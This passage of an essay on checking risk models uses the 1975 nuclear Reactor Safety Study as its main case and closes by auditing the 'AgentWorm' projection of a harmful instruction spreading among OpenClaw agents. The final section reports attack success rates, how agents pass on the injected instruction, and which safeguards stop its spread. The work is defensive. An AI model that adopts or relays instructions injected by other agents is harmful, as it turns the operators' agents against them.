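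Aviation has far stricter limits. Murray and colleagues cite a US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from the flight record alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. No manufacturer can do that before selling a new design, so the case for its safety has to rest on tests of components and a model that combines the results.

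### The 1975 reactor estimate

Nuclear engineers had the same problem, and later accidents provide a rare test of their solution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that each reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance per year of a core melt, in which its fuel overheats and melts. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed the three-year study, which cost about $4 million. His team used event trees, which follow an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system, and fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes.

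At the time, US reactors of the kind the team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk of up to 1.5% per reactor per year, 300 times the estimate. Almost all the support for the estimate therefore came from the model. By 2011, power reactors worldwide had accumulated about 14,500 reactor-years. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, count ten core melts in that time, or one per 1,450 reactor-years. At the rate estimated in 1975, the expected number was 0.7.

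That comparison includes reactors that Rasmussen's team never examined and accidents that happened before 1975, so the study may be less wrong than it appears. A companion presentation by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque gives each reactor's type, which allows narrower counts. The table counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because they had the same cause, and it uses a Poisson distribution.

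| Accidents counted | Number | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| All power reactors since 1955 | 10 | 0.7 | practically zero |
| All power reactors after 1975 | 5 | at most 0.7 | below 0.1% |
| Water-cooled types like those in the study, worldwide, after 1975 | 3 | at most 0.7 | below 4% |
| The same types, US only, after 1975 | 1 | about 0.15 | about 14% |

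The second and third rows use all 14,500 reactor-years, which is more than those reactors ran, so the true chances are lower than shown. The last row assumes 100 US plants over 30 years.

A defender of the study can fairly exclude Chernobyl, because its design was very different. They might also exclude Greifswald in East Germany, one of the three accidents in the third row, because its water-cooled reactor was a Soviet design. That leaves Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and the chance rises to as much as 17%. The US-only count most closely matches what the team studied, but it includes so few reactor-years that even an estimate ten times too low would be hard to detect.

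Others get different rates because they count different accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimate one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, or about four in 14,500 reactor-years. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so they used lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher.

The study's uncertainty range fit the accident record better than its central figure did. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque give the range's upper bound as three accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, or 4.4 expected accidents in 14,500 reactor-years. The five accidents after 1975 are compatible with that rate.

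Reactors may also have become safer. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque allow the accident rate to change steadily over time, their estimate for 2011 is about one in 31,000, slightly lower than the 1975 estimate. The 1975 summary warned against applying its figure to the reactors of 2000, which were expected to be safer. But Fukushima alone more than tripled the trend model's estimate, while raising the constant-rate model's estimate by 8%. Rose and Sweeting, using other lists, found little or no sign that the industry had learned from accidents.

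My reading of such a dispute has to allow for hindsight, since everyone who chooses which reactors to count already knows which ones melted.

 

Downer (2013) argues in *Disowning Fukushima* that experts have treated each major accident as an exception, so that none counts against the method. After an accident, it can be hard to tell a fair exclusion from an excuse. It would be easier if the modelers had written down in 1975 which reactors and kinds of damage would count.

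The study's structure was more useful than its numbers. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) reports that the study drew attention to small leaks of cooling water, which engineers had largely disregarded, and to the ways operators can stop an accident or make it worse. Both played a part in the Three Mile Island accident four years after the study.

### Varying the inputs

Modelers without data on outcomes can still run a *sensitivity analysis*, in which they change the inputs within plausible limits and see how much the result changes. If the result hardly changes when one input changes a lot, an error in that input hardly matters, provided the rest of the model is correct.

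Changing one input at a time can mislead when inputs multiply each other. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, address this by averaging each input's effect over every order in which the inputs can be changed. For example, a model might have an expected loss of $1 million before AI doubles the number of attacks and triples their chance of success, raising the loss to $6 million. Changing the number of attacks first adds $1 million, and changing the success rate then adds $4 million. In the other order, the success rate adds $2 million and the number of attacks adds $3 million. The averages are $2 million for the number of attacks and $3 million for the success rate, which add up to the full $5 million rise.

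Jackson and colleagues recommend checking whether the ranking of inputs stays the same when different experts supply the figures. In this case, if another expert thought that AI quadruples the number of attacks and only doubles their chance of success, the values would become $4.5 million and $2.5 million, and the ranking would reverse. A company deciding whether to deter attackers or strengthen its defenses should then find out which expert is right before relying on the model.

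A stable ranking shows only that the model behaves consistently. A modeler might describe misbehavior among thousands of agents as contagion when a faulty update caused it. The contact rate may then rank as the most important input whichever expert provides the figures, although contact between the agents has no effect. The faulty update gets no Shapley value because it isn't in the model.

### Fitting rival structures

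A modeler can look for this kind of fault by fitting several structures to the same data and seeing where their predictions differ. Suppose the number of affected agents is 2, 4 and 8 on the first three days. If the number doubles daily, it will be 16 on day four and 1,024 on day ten. But the formula d² − d + 2, where d is the day, also gives 2, 4 and 8. It describes slower growth, like that of a patch spreading only at its edge, and predicts 14 on day four and 92 on day ten. Both structures fit the first three counts perfectly, so those counts aren't enough to forecast day ten, though a single count on day ten would easily distinguish the two structures.

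Jackson and colleagues suggest keeping several such models and combining them, as weather forecasters do. In *Bayesian model averaging*, each model gets a weight that reflects how well it has predicted the data so far. The two models here have done equally well, so if they started with equal weights, they keep them. Their average forecast for day ten is then 558, which is not close to what either model predicts. Reporting 92 and 1,024 separately would be more honest, because the average hides how much the answer depends on how the agents are connected.

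This check works only for structures somebody has thought of. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar point about fault trees, which gave realistic odds only if engineers had enough data and could imagine the important ways a reactor might fail.

### When models agree on the best safeguard

The workshop paper treats disagreement over amounts as less worrying. It argues that two models can give very different figures for annual damage and still rank three safeguards in the same order, and that for many decisions, agreement on the ranking may matter more than accuracy.

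They are right if the models differ mainly in scale. If safeguard A halves the expected loss and B cuts it by 20%, A prevents more damage whether the loss without safeguards is $10 million or $1 billion.

Costs can change the ranking even in this simple case. If A costs $5 million and B costs $1 million, A is the better choice only if the loss without safeguards exceeds $13.3 million. With a $12 million loss, A saves $1 million after costs and B saves $1.4 million. With a $20 million loss, A saves $5 million and B saves $3 million. Two models with the same estimates of how well the safeguards work can therefore favor different safeguards if their estimates of the loss differ.

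Agreement between models is also weak evidence when they share a wrong assumption. Lévêque describes studies of French reactors by the utility EDF. The first estimated the chance of a core melt at five in 100,000 per reactor-year, and later, more detailed studies gave an estimate ten times lower. None of them included earthquakes or floods. Anyone using these studies to choose between a better backup pump and a higher flood wall would have chosen the pump whichever study they used, because a flood wall has no benefit in a model without floods. Because the estimates differed tenfold, the studies' agreement on the pump would have seemed like stronger evidence than it was.

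The number of models matters much less than how independent they are. If five models each have a 20% chance of ranking two safeguards wrongly, and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong about once in 3,000 cases. If their errors all come from one shared assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, all five will be wrong in one case out of five. Before relying on a ranking, a modeler should list the assumptions and other features the models share, and build at least one model that drops the most doubtful shared assumption. For AI agents, that could mean adding a common-cause model to a set of contagion models.

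### Matching several patterns

A single curve is easy to fit, so ecologists often test whether a model can reproduce several observed patterns at once. Volker Grimm and colleagues described this approach, called pattern-oriented modeling, in *Science* in 2005. The patterns should concern different features of the system, such as its overall growth and the behavior of individuals, and the modeler must match them all with the same parameters.

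Two patterns to check in an outbreak among agents could be the average number of others that each affected agent affects and the share of affected agents that affect nobody. If the average is one, that share is 37% when agents differ only by chance, and 62% when spreading is as uneven as it was with Kimi-K2.6 in the shared-file simulations. The average growth rate is the same in both cases, so counting affected agents would hardly distinguish them, but measuring the share that affect nobody would.

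Each additional pattern makes it less likely that a wrong model will match them all by chance. A wrong model with a 30% chance of matching any one pattern has a 2.7% chance of matching three, if the patterns are independent. If all three follow from the total number of cases, matching them is barely stronger evidence than matching the total. The modeler can only use patterns that somebody recorded, and records of AI agents usually leave out the messages the agents read and ignored.

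### Recording predictions and assumptions

A modeler who tests 20 useless predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. Recording predictions in advance prevents the modeler from reporting only that one. The record should include the model's code and inputs, the data for testing the predictions, the scoring method and the rule for which events count. Predictions recorded in advance may still not be worth testing. A forecast that a platform will have at least one misbehaving agent next year is almost sure to come true, so we learn little about the model when it does.

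Even a good model goes out of date. Jackson and colleagues propose a register that lists each assumption, the evidence for it and the modelers' confidence in it. They would revise a model both at fixed dates and after relevant changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack.

A register is more useful if each entry has a numerical trigger for revision. Suppose modelers assume that operators clean 20% of affected agents per day. They could agree to revise that figure if operators clean ten or fewer of the next 100 affected agents within a day. If the figure is right, a count that low will occur only about 0.6% of the time.

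*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes an assumption that should have set off such a trigger. According to the group, reactor risk assessments assumed that plants always met safety requirements, although plants reported more than a thousand violations each year. But a register only helps with assumptions that people noticed they were making.

### Asking outsiders

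Outside reviewers may notice errors the modelers missed. If two of them work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many errors remain. For example, one might find 12 errors and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first found, so those 10 are probably about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 20. Together they found 16, leaving about 4. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same kinds of error, as people with the same training often do.

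Review exposed a fault in the Reactor Safety Study before any accident did. Downer reports that a panel of safety experts told Congress in 1977 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty, and that a review group sponsored by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission made a similar criticism in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The choice of reviewers and contractors also matters. Brookhaven National Laboratory, the preferred contractor for the study, objected that there was too little data to estimate accident probabilities, and the government eventually replaced it.

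The workshop participants thought that an organization that sells services to AI developers should not also audit their models. Some participants wanted developers to produce the basic risk models and outsiders with information of their own to challenge them. They also wanted sensitive details shared only with trusted technical bodies, which protects against misuse but leaves fewer people able to find mistakes.

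The table brings the checks together.

| Check | Procedure | Can expose | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Measure one parameter and compare it with the model's figure | A wrong parameter | Missing steps, wrong structure |
| Backtest | Predict data not used for fitting | Overfitting, trends that don't last | Later changes |
| Brier score | Average the squared errors of probability forecasts | Overconfidence, failure to tell high risks from low ones | Errors in tiny probabilities |
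| Interval coverage | Count the outcomes inside the stated ranges | Ranges that are too narrow | Ranges that are too wide |
| Rule of three | Divide 3 by the number of event-free periods | Safety claims the record can't support | Unnoticed events, changing risks |
| Sensitivity and Shapley analysis | Vary the inputs and compare their effects | Conclusions that rest on weak figures | Anything outside the model |
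| Rival structures | Fit different models to the same data | Conclusions that depend on structure | Assumptions the models share |
| Pattern test | Match several patterns with one set of parameters | A right total for the wrong reason | Patterns nobody recorded |
| Recorded predictions | Fix the forecast and scoring beforehand | Selective reporting, later excuses | Predictions too easy to fail |
| Assumption register | Give each assumption its evidence and a trigger | Outdated assumptions | Assumptions nobody noticed |
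| Independent review | Let outsiders test the model with their own data | Errors the modelers overlooked | Blind spots the reviewers share |

### Auditing the OpenClaw projection

One possible test case is *AgentWorm*, which projects that about 95% of OpenClaw agents would end up carrying a harmful instruction. An audit starts by separating what the researchers measured from what they assumed.

| Part of the projection | Basis | Evidence that would count against it |
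|---|---|---|
| Adoption probability of 0.40 to 0.84 | Measured in 2,250 testbed trials | Much lower rates in ordinary traffic |
| Agents don't remove the instruction themselves | Measured in 90 trials | Agents losing it during longer use |
| Five contacts per cycle | Assumed | Logs showing far fewer |
| Clean-up of 5% or 50% per cycle | Assumed | Operators responding faster |
| Uniform mixing | Assumed | Contacts mostly within small, closed groups |
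| 40,000 agents | OpenClaw usage data | None, since the long-run share doesn't depend on it |

For the second row, the researchers restarted affected agents five times in each of 90 trials, and no agent removed the instruction. By the rule of three, the chance that an agent removes it within five restarts is at most about 3.3%, at 95% confidence. This supports the decision to attribute all recovery to people, at least over short periods.

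The researchers measured the adoption probability but assumed the contact and clean-up rates, which have far more influence on their headline figure, the long-run share. Raising the adoption probability from 0.40 to 0.84 increases the share only from 95% to 97%.

Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. They adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed framework, and tested it with the language model that had been least resistant on OpenClaw. The attack succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the most similar attack on OpenClaw. That difference is large for anyone choosing a framework, but it changes the projected long-run share by only about one percentage point.

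Comparing safeguards reveals a structural fault, which comes from counting a trial as a success only if the agent also carries out the harmful action. When the researchers restricted which commands agents could run, none carried out the harmful action. The success rate fell to zero, and the projection's equations then give no outbreak. But agents still passed the instruction on in 70% of trials, and using that figure as the adoption probability gives a long-run share of 97%.

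The researchers warn that the zero is misleading. But anyone who ranked safeguards by the projection would rate restricting commands as highly as OpenClaw's isolation setting, which did stop the instruction from spreading. Using the rate at which agents pass the instruction on would correct this without a new experiment.

Releasing a harmless message on a real platform could test the projection's structure and might refute it as a warning about OpenClaw. Researchers would first measure the message's adoption probability and the platform's contact and clean-up rates, then release the message with the operators' consent. If those rates implied an R0 of 21 but the message died out from each of ten separate starting points, that would be strong evidence against the model. Even with very uneven spreading (a dispersion of 0.1), this result would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the model were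 correct.

The first experiment should be a simpler one with no spreading message. Researchers could ask a random sample of OpenClaw operators for logs that show the rate at which each agent contacts other agents, and how long operators take to notice and correct a harmless fault. Multiplying the contact rate by the time to correction gives the number of contacts an affected agent would make before its operator corrected the fault. Contacts vary greatly between agents, so the sample has to be large. If the standard deviation is three times the average, a sample of 900 agents would give a standard error of 10% of the average.

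The researchers should write down what each result would mean before they see the logs. The 95% figure assumes about 100 contacts before clean-up. With 10 contacts, the projection's equations give 72% for the most resistant language model. An outbreak would die out below about 2.6 contacts among agents using that model, and below about 1.3 among agents using the least resistant model. The average should give busy agents more weight because they are more likely to be affected.
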